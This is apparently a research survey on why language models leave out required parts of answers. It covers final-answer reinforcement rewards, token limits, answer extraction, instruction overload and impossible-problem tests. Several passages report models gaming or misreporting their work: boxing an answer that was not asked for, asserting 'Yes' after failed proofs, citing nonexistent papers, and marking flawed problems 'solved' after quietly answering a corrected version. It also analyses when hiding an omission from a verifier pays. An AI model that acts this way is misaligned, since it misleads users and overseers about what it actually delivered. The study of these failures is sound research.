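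QwQ, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, correctly found the answer "all even numbers". It then wrote that the problem called for a boxed answer and that "the minimal solution is typically expected", and it boxed the number 2. Neither the problem nor the prompt asked for a box or a minimal solution, so both ideas probably came from training. The box probably didn't lower QwQ's score, since it averaged 0.0 on this problem and its proof had evidently failed too. But a program or reader that checked only the box would have found 2 instead of all even numbers.

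Problem 6 asks for a proof that one can always divide some cupcakes fairly. Google's Flash-Thinking abandoned several attempts, wrote that finding the correct argument needed further investigation, and then gave "Yes" as its final answer.

Petrov and colleagues also connect training to the models' tendency to check a few small cases and assume that the pattern continues, which often works when only the final number is graded. In a clear case of substitution, Flash-Thinking proved the claim in Problem 2 for one particular polynomial and concluded that it held for all of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited papers that don't exist, much as System C did in First Proof, but the suspected cause here is training with internet access that the model lacked during the test.

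### Why an omission can cost nothing

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers starts with the model writing several solutions to the same problem. A program extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with a stored one. The reward is

r = 1 if the two answers match, and r = 0 otherwise.

In the version that Li and colleagues used for one stage of SU-01's training, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward. It then adjusts the model to make solutions with a positive difference more likely and those with a negative difference less likely, regardless of the quality of the argument.

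Suppose the training set stores only the answer to part (b), n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, for the three-part problem about aₙ and Sₙ at the beginning of this report. The model writes four solutions.

| Solution | Per-part score | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything proved | 4/4 | 1 | +1/2 |
| Formula for Sₙ derived, (a) and (c) missing | 1/4 | 1 | +1/2 |
| (a) and both directions of (c) proved, no formula | 3/4 | 0 | −1/2 |
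| (a) proved, wrong formula, (c) missing | 1/4 | 0 | −1/2 |

Training makes the first two solutions more likely by the same rule, so leaving out (a) and (c) doesn't reduce the reward. The third solution becomes less likely, although it establishes three times as much as the second. Even a complete solution would get no reward if it ended with a box around the answer to (c), because the program would compare that answer with the formula for Sₙ. If length is limited, omitting the unrewarded parts might even help, since it leaves more room for (b).

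The reward can still improve an unrewarded part if the rewarded part depends on it. A model that doesn't notice that aₙ = n² will struggle to find Sₙ, so training favours noticing it. But guessing the pattern from 1, 4, 9, 16 earns the same reward as proving it by induction. The reward doesn't improve part (c) in this way, because part (b) doesn't depend on it.

Problems that only ask for a proof don't fit this kind of training. Li and colleagues collected 25,254 problems for reinforcement learning, and 16,287 of them (about 64%) had no answer that a program could check reliably.

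### Does this explain the missing parts?

The mechanism is simple, but showing that it causes omissions in practice is harder. Responses with correct answers but bad justifications may offer some evidence. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moëll (2025) gave eight models the same 50 word problems and checked all 400 responses by hand. Of the 211 responses with a correct final answer, 21 had errors in the worked solution.

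The worst problem in this respect asks whether one can put the numbers 1 to 12 on the edges of a cube so that the four edges of every face have the same sum, and if so, what the sum is. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the sum must be 2 × 78/6 = 26. Seven of the eight models found this value. A complete solution must also show that a suitable arrangement exists, and only o3-mini did this. One such arrangement has 10, 4, 7, 5 around the top, 3, 8, 6, 9 directly below them, and 1, 12, 2, 11 on the upright edges, starting at the left end of the edge marked 10.

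Several models argued that an arrangement must exist because the total divides evenly among the faces, but even division doesn't guarantee one. If 300 replaces 12, the total still divides evenly and every face would have to add up to 122, but any face containing 300 exceeds that.

A final-answer reward could explain a correct number with the construction missing, but it can't be the only cause, because the non-reasoning models in the study had the problem more often. For Mixtral, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, 8 of 32 correct answers (25%) came with wrong solutions. For o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which had much more training with this kind of reward, it was 10 of 153 (about 7%). The reasoning models were also better at mathematics, so these figures don't rule out the reward as one cause.

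In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that the small model Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 55.8% on olympiad problems with final answers but only 20.4% on a set of olympiad proofs. An experienced grader on their team thought that the model's circular arguments and unjustified simplifications clearly resulted from too much optimisation for final answers. Some gap is to be expected, because the two sets contain different problems and proofs are harder.

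Qu and colleagues then trained the model to imitate about 7,500 proofs by a much larger model. The smaller model's proof score nearly doubled, to 39.5%, while its final-answer score rose only from 55.8% to 57.5%. The original model could apparently solve more problems than it wrote up properly.

Li and colleagues measured both abilities after each stage of training, which gives the best evidence on either side.

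| Stage of SU-01's training | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitating rigorous solutions | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for final answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for whole proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |

In the third row, the proof scores rose by 19 and 10 points, whereas they should have fallen if final-answer rewards taught models to neglect proofs. Perhaps the model had already learned to write full proofs by imitation and kept doing so while it got better at solving problems. The last row fits that explanation of neglected proofs better, because scores on final answers and basic proofs barely changed while scores on advanced proofs rose by 13 points. But that stage also trained the model to repair its own failed proofs and reused rare successes, so the new reward may not account for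 the whole gain.

So rewarding answers does not seem to make proofs worse, but it plausibly does nothing to correct a model that leaves parts out.

#### Perhaps the model couldn't do it

A competing explanation is that models leave out what they can't do. The USAMO results offer some support for this, because most models scored almost nothing even though the prompt explicitly required proofs.

The essay *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* examines a single step in Problem 2, which concerns a polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of degree k has at least one zero coefficient, and the solver has to prove that the polynomial has a non-real root. The standard solution begins by supposing that all the roots are real and keeping only k + 1 of them. The smaller polynomial still satisfies the conditions, so it is enough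 to prove the case n = k + 1.

None of the models found this step, even in dozens of extra attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. They also missed it when the prompt asked only for observations that might be useful. Yet o4-mini could explain why the step was valid once the prompt mentioned it. The models don't seem to have skipped a part they could have written out.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* gives contrary evidence. In its best of four attempts at each 2025 IMO problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one medium-difficulty problem and earned substantial partial credit on two easier ones, where the remaining faults seemed fairly minor. Epoch AI saw Google Deep Think's gold-medal result as realising potential that earlier models already had.

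The two explanations overlap, because a model may be unable to do something because training never rewarded it, but they suggest different remedies. If all the solutions in a group lack the same part, they all get the same reward for it, so their differences from the average are zero and the algorithm learns nothing about that part. Rewarding a part therefore helps only if the model sometimes gets it right. Qu and colleagues dropped problems on which no attempt succeeded.

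None of these studies ran a direct test, which would train two copies of one model on the same multi-part problems, rewarding one copy for a single part and the other for every part, and then count each copy's omissions.

### Rewards for whole proofs

The obvious response is to reward the proof. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 0, 1/2 or 1, and trained a model, called a verifier, to predict those scores. They then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a second model to write proofs.

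The grading instructions require a solution to present the answer, if the problem asks for one, and to prove it. A solution with "severe omissions" gets 0, and one with only some details left out gets 1/2. The verifier decides how serious a missing part is. A proof that cites a result without proving it cannot get full marks. This rule would have caught the invented theorem in First Proof's 4C, but it would also penalise almost any normal research paper.

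Shao and colleagues also rewarded the model for grading its own proof honestly. The total reward is 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If the proof lacks a required result and the verifier gives it 0, the model still gets 0.24 for a well-argued self-assessment that acknowledges the gap, but gets nothing if the self-assessment rates the proof as perfect.

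If the verifier misses the omission with probability m and then gives the proof a score of 1, claiming that the proof is perfect has an expected reward of m, and admitting the omission has an expected reward of 0.24(1 − m) + 0.76m. Hiding the omission therefore has the higher expected reward when m is above one half, which is also the break-even point under First Proof's negative scores.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, largely copied this reward for one of their Nemotron models but set the weight of the self-assessment to zero, so the model earns no more for disclosing a gap than for hiding it.

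#### Marking schemes

The essay on Problem 2 suggested rewarding models for each step in a marking scheme, and Qu and colleagues later did something similar. They had Gemini 3 Pro write a seven-point scheme for each problem, and a smaller judge model applied it during training. One scheme gives 1 point for an inequality, 4 for showing that a sequence is bounded and 2 for showing that it eventually repeats. It also caps certain solutions at 5 points if they prove only that the sequence is bounded.

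In general, such a reward is a weighted sum of scores for separate criteria, as in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives a criterion no credit if the response is "incorrect or missing". For research tasks, *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the per-part score as the reward, which is the share of criteria that the response meets.

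With the per-part score as the reward, the four solutions in the earlier example get 1, 1/4, 3/4 and 1/4. The average is 9/16, so the bare formula now becomes less likely. The third solution never gives the formula but still scores 3/16 above average, so it becomes more likely. The all-parts score would give 1, 0, 0 and 0, so only the complete solution would become more likely. But it gives no reward until the model produces a complete solution, so the per-part score may be better early in training and the all-parts score later.

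*Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer (2026)* requires the model to write each step of its proof for a logic problem with the premises, the conclusion and the rule that connects them, so that a formal verifier can check the proof behind the chosen answer. This addresses missing justification, but each problem has only one answer to select, so it doesn't test whether the model leaves out other parts.

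#### What changed, and what nobody counted

After training with rewards based on marking schemes, QED-Nano's score rose from 33.3% to 44.9% on one set of proofs, but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on another. Its final-answer score rose by ten points, even though Qu and colleagues didn't train it on answer-only problems. Together with the SU-01 results, this suggests that either kind of reward makes a model better at solving problems in general.

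Competition results also improved. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems with extensive searching and checking. Nemotron scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two, which the model-based graders had scored too high.

None of these projects reports completeness separately. DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier gives one score for the whole proof, and SU-01's proof reward is a single 1 or 0. Moshkov and colleagues came closer to measuring completeness when they chose which proofs to submit, because they told the judge models to identify the milestones of a complete solution. But they also told the judges to return only one score, from 0 to 7. A higher average score could therefore mean fewer omissions, fewer errors or both.

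Qu and colleagues could probably test whether a model is still most likely to miss the last checkpoint after training. Their marking schemes list the checkpoints for about 5,000 problems, so they could count how often the model misses each one before and after training.

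## Reasoning that does not reach the delivered answer

Reasoning models sometimes work through most of a problem and then deliver no result, or leave out a result they have already found, even though rewarding correct final answers should at least teach them to deliver one. The user sees the same omission in both cases, but the causes and remedies differ.

### Questions that extended thinking made worse

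*KMMMU* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on questions with images from Korean civil-service, technical and olympiad exams. The models included two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B: Instruct, which answers without extended thinking, and Thinking, which writes a long reasoning trace first. In Math and Statistics, Thinking scored 49.9% and Instruct 43.9%, but Thinking also gave wrong answers to some questions that Instruct answered correctly.

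To find out why, Lee and colleagues sampled 25 reversals from each of Math and Statistics, Engineering, and Natural Sciences. Two authors reviewed the image, question, model output and official answer for each, and settled disagreements by discussion. In 18 of the 25 Math and Statistics reversals (72%), they found no obviously worse reasoning. The Thinking version had often developed a partly correct or plausible solution but stopped before producing a fully resolved final answer.

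The other two subjects looked different. In one engineering question, about a diagram of how component failures combine, both versions misidentified the gate at the top. The Instruct version corrected the mistake. The Thinking version kept the wrong gate and derived a consistent but wrong answer, which is an error rather than an omission.

Lee and colleagues give no mathematics example, but the earlier problem about Sₙ could illustrate this failure. Suppose a model sums the identity for cubes, obtains 3Sₙ + 3n(n + 1)/2 + n = (n + 1)³ − 1, and stops. Every line is correct and a little algebra would give the formula, but the model has not given a closed form for part (b).

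#### How much 25 cases can show

If the 25 cases were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the 72% would be 52% to 86%. How Lee and colleagues selected the questions matters more than this uncertainty. Instruct had solved all of them, so the Thinking version could probably solve them too, and faulty reasoning should be rarer among them than among wrong answers in general. The 72% is therefore not an estimate of the share of the model's mathematical failures that come from unfinished answers.

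The sample also has no comparison group, because nobody counted how often Instruct failed to finish on the questions that only Thinking got right. Both versions generate text with some randomness, so some reversals would disappear on another run. The paper doesn't report how often the two inspectors initially disagreed.

A separate check in the same paper does suggest that unfinished answers were common. Three annotators read 100 outputs from each of six models. They found no complete final answer in 31% of the outputs from the 32B Thinking model, compared with 1% for GPT-5 mini. If that 31% held for the whole benchmark, the model's overall accuracy of 37.8% would correspond to about 55% accuracy on the questions it answered. This estimate is rough because the sample had a higher share of open-ended questions than the benchmark. Long thinking can't be the only cause, since a 2B Instruct model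 had the highest rate, 51%.

On problems with several required results, however, extended thinking may help a model give every part of the answer, provided that it finishes. Among the questions that only the Thinking version got right, the clearest gains came on those with several requested outputs or several correct options. The Instruct version often gave only some of the components, even after solving the problem correctly. Lee and colleagues do not count these cases, but the gains were also large across all multiple-answer and open-form questions.

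### Four ways to lose a result

The 18 finalisation failures in KMMMU could have several causes, and Lee and colleagues don't sort them by cause. The table shows how each of four mechanisms could leave the closed form out of an answer to part (b).

| Mechanism | Reasoning trace | Delivered answer |
|---|---|---|
| The length limit arrives first | Breaks off in the middle of the algebra | None |
| The model repeats itself | Reaches the formula, then checks n = 1, 2 and 3 over and over | None |
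| The model stops early | Reaches an equation that contains Sₙ | Ends with that equation |
| The result stays in the trace | Contains the formula | Covers (a) and (c) without giving the formula |

#### The limit arrives first

Developers limit how many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a model may generate. Some small models need such a limit because they don't always stop on their own. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), the thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B sometimes reasoned indefinitely, and without a limit their benchmark scores were near zero. The evaluators forced the thinking phase to end after 32,000 tokens. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably.

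Raising the token limit may not recover many correct answers, because the reasoning in a truncated trace can be wrong as well as unfinished. In *You Only Think Once* (2026), a study of models that read images, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 was right 62.2% of the time when it finished thinking. When the researchers allowed up to 80,000 tokens, most of the unfinished traces reached a conclusion, but fewer than a quarter of them ended with the right answer. The traces that finished early probably belonged to easier questions. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, also saw little benefit from a higher limit when they asked models to count identical items. Sixteen models used up the original limit while reasoning. With a limit four times as high, the longest sequence they could usually count exactly grew by a median of about a dozen items.

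Some truncated traces are close to a final answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) checked every 2,048 tokens which answer a model would give at that point. On two problem sets, the answer stopped changing before the end of the thinking in 88% and 83% of traces. In half of all traces, this happened within the first 36% of the thinking. The model usually wrote the answer down as a conclusion much later, so a limit that falls in between can cut off a correct answer before the model states it.

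*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. These measurements concern problems with one answer. When a problem has several, the extra reasoning could also use up tokens needed for the remaining answers. Suppose each of four required results takes 2,000 tokens to find and another 2,000 to check. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, the model would run out after checking the third result, although all four would have fitted into 8,000 tokens without the checks.

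#### The model repeats itself

A model can also use up its token limit without making any progress. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested five models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the outputs ended before the model finished thinking, mainly because it kept repeating itself. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes the same repetition in small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and cites earlier evidence that these models repeat themselves far more than R1 does.

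The loop can also begin after the thinking phase has ended. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) describes models that keep reasoning after the &lt;/think&gt; marker, which closes a reasoning trace, and sometimes repeat "Wait, let me continue" until they reach the limit. On one question about an angle, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote an 8,192-token answer that gave no result. With an intervention called EAB, it gave the correct value, 116, in 24 tokens. On other problems, EAB made the answer run to the limit.

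#### The model stops early

Stopping too soon was a bigger problem for models without extended thinking. *Well, Keep Thinking* (Jin, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) sorted the wrong answers Llama 3.1 8B gave on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math word problems. In 58.05% of them the model wrote nothing, and in 31.7% it wrote something without any real reasoning, such as the question again. Only 5.45% contained reasoning that stopped short or went off track, and these come closest to a solution with a missing final result.

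Jin and colleagues then had a program insert the word "Well" as soon as ending the text became one of the model's two most likely next steps. The model then continued from there. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 7.0% to 34.6%. But when the prompt already told the model to think step by step, the same insertion lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 34.3%. The insertion can therefore disrupt a model that is already reasoning, even though it helps one that would otherwise say nothing.

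#### The result stays in the trace

In the remaining mechanism, the model has enough room and finishes normally, but the delivered answer omits something in the trace. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) studied this with mathematical problems from which a necessary premise had been removed, so the right response was to ask for the missing information. Among the cases where DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Plus failed to ask, 19% to 28% had traces that identified the need to ask, depending on the model and prompt.

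One trace included the conclusion that "the best approach here is to request more details" and a draft question for the user. The delivered answer left out the question and gave a definite value. The true share of such cases could be higher, because the judge model used to find them read only the first ten steps of long traces.

The percentages don't apply to required results in mathematics, such as a formula or half of a proof, because what these models left out was a question. They do show that a model can write down what the user needs and then omit it from the answer.

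A related mismatch occurs when a user pushes for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which the trace reached the correct option but the model delivered a wrong one. In 84% of them, the model still gave the correct letter the highest probability immediately before answering. More thinking would probably not have helped in these cases, since the model already favored the correct option.

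### How answer-extraction software hides and invents omissions

Benchmarks usually use a program to find the final answer in a model's output. If the program misses the answer, the output wrongly appears to lack one. Jo and colleagues applied several extraction rules to the same kind of output. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% under a rule that accepts only a few exact phrases and 89.6% under one that accepts more variants. Nearly all the answers that the strict rule missed were present in the output. The choice of rule also changed which model ranked first on MMLU.

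Lenient rules, by contrast, can give credit when the model never finished its answer. One of them takes the last single capital letter in the output as the chosen option, and in one case it picked up a "C" that was a unit of measurement. Qwen3-8B left its thinking unfinished in 6.2% of outputs, yet this rule found a usable letter in about 96% of those and marked 42% of them correct. Random letters would be right about 25% of the time with four options, so the correct matches seem to reflect some real reasoning as well as luck.

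Jo and colleagues instead give the model its own output again, followed by "Answer:", and use what it writes next. This raised MMLU scores by 1.2 to 5.0 points, and it works even when the trace never states an answer. Much smaller models could do this last step nearly as well. A model with 1 billion parameters, given Qwen3-32B's reasoning, scored 86.9%, compared with 87.1% when Qwen3-32B finished its own answers.

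The extra step is a sensible way to measure what a model can work out. But it supplies a result that the user of the original output never received, so a benchmark that uses it will undercount the omissions that users encounter.

Giving the grader the whole output can also hide omissions. When Lee and colleagues gave their judge model only the extracted answer, it agreed with human annotators on every output from the 32B Thinking model that lacked a complete answer, because an empty extraction counted as wrong. When they gave it the full response, agreement on those outputs fell to 20%, presumably because the judge gave credit for reasoning that never reached a conclusion.

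### Impossible problems reported as solved

Even a delivered answer can contradict itself about whether it is complete. Yang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* with 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and a flawed version that one changed value or assumption makes impossible. Two independent solvers had to agree on every answer to one part in a million.

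Fourteen models received the problems without a warning about flaws. Each reply had to end with a structured answer containing the requested values and a status, either "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or if it left out a required value.

In one family of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads make the left end lift by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version of the problem a gauge shows it has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both pointed out the contradiction. GPT-6 Astra reported "cannot solve", while Claude Fable 5.1 ignored the gauge, calculated the values for a lifted beam and reported "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

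Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the fewest flawed problems, 2 of 30, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but 11 answered a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. Eight of the 12 involved the beam and its gauge, where ignoring one instrument is a natural way to fix the problem, so the pattern may be less common in other problems.

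In these 11 replies, the model disclosed its substitution, but not where every reader would look. Six mentioned the correction in the structured answer's reasons field, and five only in the surrounding prose. A program that read only the status would miss the change, although an engineer would find it by reading the whole reply. Some First Proof solutions also contained an easily missed admission of their gaps.

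#### The effect of a warning

Yang and Wang also tested nine of the pairs using a warned prompt, with instructions to check for flaws and not to solve a flawed problem. The prompt also replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and a field for the type of defect. Every model that had missed flaws rejected more flawed problems with this prompt. Opus 5 went from 3 of 9 to all 9, and Sonnet 5 from 0 to 8. However, five models also wrongly rejected more valid problems, up to three of nine.

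A later test on four Anthropic models kept the original instructions and changed only the reporting fields. The table gives the number of problems out of 30, except for Sonnet 5, whose retest covered 16 matched pairs because of a usage limit.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, "cannot solve" | Flawed problems rejected, "flawed" | Valid problems solved, "cannot solve" | Valid problems solved, "flawed" |
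|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 | 30 | 28 | 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 | 30 | 29 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

One possible reason is that "flawed" fits better than "cannot solve" when a model has just solved a corrected version of the problem. The new fields probably also prompted more checking, since Opus 4.8 had not even mentioned most of the flaws it missed in the first test, and with them it rejected all 30.

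The size of the effect is less certain than it appears in the table. Under the original format, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs, compared with 12 in the retest. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its answers vary that much.

#### What this says about missing parts

The study is about missing warnings that a problem is flawed, rather than missing parts of an answer. A flawed problem has no correct set of values, so giving none counts as the right response. Withholding the values would be an omission if the problem were solvable and required several results.

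Yang and Wang also scored the replies by status alone, ignoring withheld values, and got the same result for all 840 calls in the main test, so no reply reported "solved" while leaving a required value blank. A separate field for each required value may therefore prevent silent omissions in multi-part problems, at least for numbers. However, the study had no comparison without such fields, and a field can hold a wrong value. It would also be harder to design a field that shows whether a proof covers both directions of a classification.

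### What a reviewer can learn from the trace

A reasoning trace can help a reviewer see why a result is missing. If the formula for Sₙ appears in the trace, asking the model to restate its answer may be enough, but if the trace stops in the middle of the algebra, the model still has to finish the derivation. In either case, part (b) counts as missing because the user received only the delivered answer.

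A formula in the trace doesn't show that the model had solved the problem, because it might be a guess that the model later rejected. A faulty trace also doesn't mean that the final answer is wrong. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models sometimes gave a correct final answer after researchers deliberately corrupted the reasoning trace, even when the researchers removed the question and left only the faulty trace.

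The length of a trace isn't a good guide to how much work went into each part. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines about 168,000 steps at which the written reasoning did not match an internal measure of the model's answer. Most often, the model's answer was already fixed and it kept writing plausible steps. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed the accuracy of the final answers. Several pages of reasoning about part (c) could therefore do very little to determine its answer.

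Reference solutions don't help much with this kind of reading. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) analyses 24 traces that contained a reasoning error but ended with a correct answer. Giving a monitor the correct answer did not help it find the errors, because nothing in the final answer pointed to them. In one trace, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute adds mass to the bridge. The model argued that the amplitude decreases and answered "down", which happens to be right for the frequency too, although the trace contains no argument about the frequency.

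Only two of the 24 traces had a serious gap in the argument for the answer. In most of the others, the model repaired the error later or made it while exploring an idea. A reviewer who checks traces for faults will therefore find many that don't matter, and will also have more to read.

Many reviewers can't read a model's reasoning trace. Huang and colleagues tested five models but could study the reasoning of only two, because the providers of the other three did not release it.

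## Requirements dropped as their number grows

A prompt that asks for many things gives a model more opportunities to leave one out. Researchers measure this by varying the number of requirements while keeping the task the same. Models have become much better at meeting very simple requirements. In May 2026, Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reported that GPT-5.5 missed only about 1% of the words when asked to include 5,000 specific words in one report. A year earlier, the best model missed nearly a third when asked to include 500.

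### Counting keywords

Both figures come from IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025). The prompt asks for a business report and lists 10 to 500 words that the report must include exactly as written. A program then searches the report for each word. Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested 20 models, with five runs at each list length. The table shows five of the models.

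| Model | Words included, list of 100 | List of 250 | List of 500 | Share of errors at 500 that were omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4% | 84.8% | 68.9% | 87% |
| o3, high effort | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4% | 74.0% | 48.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4o | 49.0% | 22.2% | 15.4% | 93% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% | 97% |

The remaining errors are alterations, such as "strategic" instead of "strategy". Omissions made up a growing share of errors as the lists got longer, rising from 65% at 100 words to 84% at 500 for GPT-4.1. The true shares may be slightly lower because the program can count alterations as omissions. It recognises an alteration only if it finds at least the first 80% of the required word. The paper's own example, "accountable" for "accountability", matches only the first 9 of 14 letters, so it would count as an omission.

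According to a judge model, most models' reports stayed coherent even as they left out required words, so a reader without the list would have had little reason to suspect an omission. The main exceptions were o3 and o4-mini. When the list had 500 words, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to come from the list. A longer list therefore makes the report harder to write as well as making the list harder to keep track of, and the test can't separate the two effects.

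Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems, first repeated the test on three of the older models and got similar curves. The newer models included all 500 words, so the company enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro started dropping words at around 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000.

The newer models also failed in different ways. When asked to include several thousand words, GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped halfway with a note that they could not all fit into a coherent report, so the gap was declared. Above 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and produced little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 often refused to answer because some word combinations triggered a safety filter, even after Arize had removed dangerous words. Arize made only 92 calls to GPT-5.5 and 56 to DeepSeek, so the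 thresholds are approximate, but an improvement this large is unlikely to be noise.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used a task that avoids the problem of coherence. The model copies a meaningless text while applying rules, each of which replaces one word with another. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle about 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. So the number of rules a model can follow is not fixed, even when the rules are independent and of the same kind. A November follow-up, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026), applies the same protocol to seven models and revises the capacity estimates by treating variance more carefully.

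### Position in the list

Jaroslawicz and colleagues also divided the error rate in the last third of the list by the rate in the first third. For most models, this ratio peaked at around 150 to 200 words, where late words were missed noticeably more often, and then fell towards 1. GPT-4.1 mini had a ratio of 3.4 at 100 words and 1.6 at 500. They suggest that a moderately overloaded model follows early instructions more reliably than late ones, while a heavily overloaded model drops instructions throughout the list.

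The ratios are unreliable when there are few errors. With 100 required words, Claude Opus 4 without extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 4 with it each made about 26 errors over five runs, but their ratios were 0.28 and 3.33. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of position in lists of ten instructions. In an experiment that Kutomanov reviews, with 3 to 20 required words, GPT-4 was more likely to include early words and Llama 3 8B was more likely to include late ones. A model is therefore unlikely to omit the last part of a four-part problem merely because it comes last.

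Position matters more when each item needs a lot of reasoning and the items share a token limit. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value for each question and one limit on reasoning tokens for the whole exam. The models could answer in any order, but they mostly followed the printed order and put less effort into later questions. After adjusting for difficulty, the correlation between a question's position and the effort put into it was −0.17 with 5 questions and −0.48 with 20.

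The models attempted a smaller share of the questions when given more of them. Fan and colleagues counted a question as attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or the model returned to it. On average, the five models they ran themselves attempted 4.0 of 5 questions but only 8.1 of 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash attempted 4.7 of 20 and spent no reasoning on 69% of the 20. Point values made almost no difference. Telling the models to plan spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the questions worth most. So a model that is short of tokens may still omit the final result, even if the prompt says that result carries most of the marks.

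### Requirements that code models overlook

The keyword tests list every requirement explicitly. Programming tasks are closer to mathematics problems, because one sentence may contain several requirements and others go unstated. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) found completeness problems in 44.5% of 600 reasoning traces, from six models on 100 tasks each. The models, which include DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from late 2024 to mid-2025, so the percentage is not a guide to current models.

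Three graduate students from a group of 21 assessed each trace. They read the task, listed its essential requirements and marked each one "addressed" or "not addressed" in the reasoning. The trace's completeness score is the fraction of requirements marked "addressed". The students also looked for unusual inputs that the model had failed to consider.

In the worked example, the program has to generate a random string and compare it with another. The annotators list four requirements:

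1. The string's length lies within given bounds.
2. Its characters come from a given set.
3. The program computes the similarity.
4. The program returns its results as a tuple, a fixed group of values.

A requirement counts as addressed if the trace contains an explicit commitment to meet it. This trace contains one for each of the first three requirements but never mentions returning a tuple, so its score should be 3/4. The paper reports 4/5 without naming a fifth requirement.

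The 44.5% corresponds to 267 traces. In 193 of these, the model failed to consider unusual inputs, such as an empty file or a value of the wrong type. In the other 74, about 12% of all traces, the model missed a stated requirement or broke off its reasoning. One task, for instance, asked for a program that doubles the numbers in some data, including numbers inside longer text. The model's plan covered text consisting entirely of a number but left out numbers inside longer text.

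These are omissions from reasoning traces, and the finished code may still do something that is missing from the trace. Completeness was also only weakly related to whether the code worked. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.22 on the hard tasks and −0.10 on the others.

An intervention by Xue and colleagues gives stronger evidence that shorter reasoning can lead to omissions. They took tasks that the models had solved and asked for the same reasoning in fewer steps. When one model went from seven steps to four, it no longer planned to read the input file, write the output file or return the output's location, and the program failed. On another task, going from six steps to nine added three missing checks and fixed the program, but asking for more steps did not help consistently.

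### The same questions, alone and together

A low score on a long list of requirements may come from items that are hard on their own rather than from the length of the list. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues gave models up to ten writing instructions at once. When given a single instruction, GPT-4o always included a title if asked, but met a character-count requirement only 62% of the time. If combining instructions did no harm and failures were independent, GPT-4o would still follow all of ten typical instructions from their set only about a third of the time.

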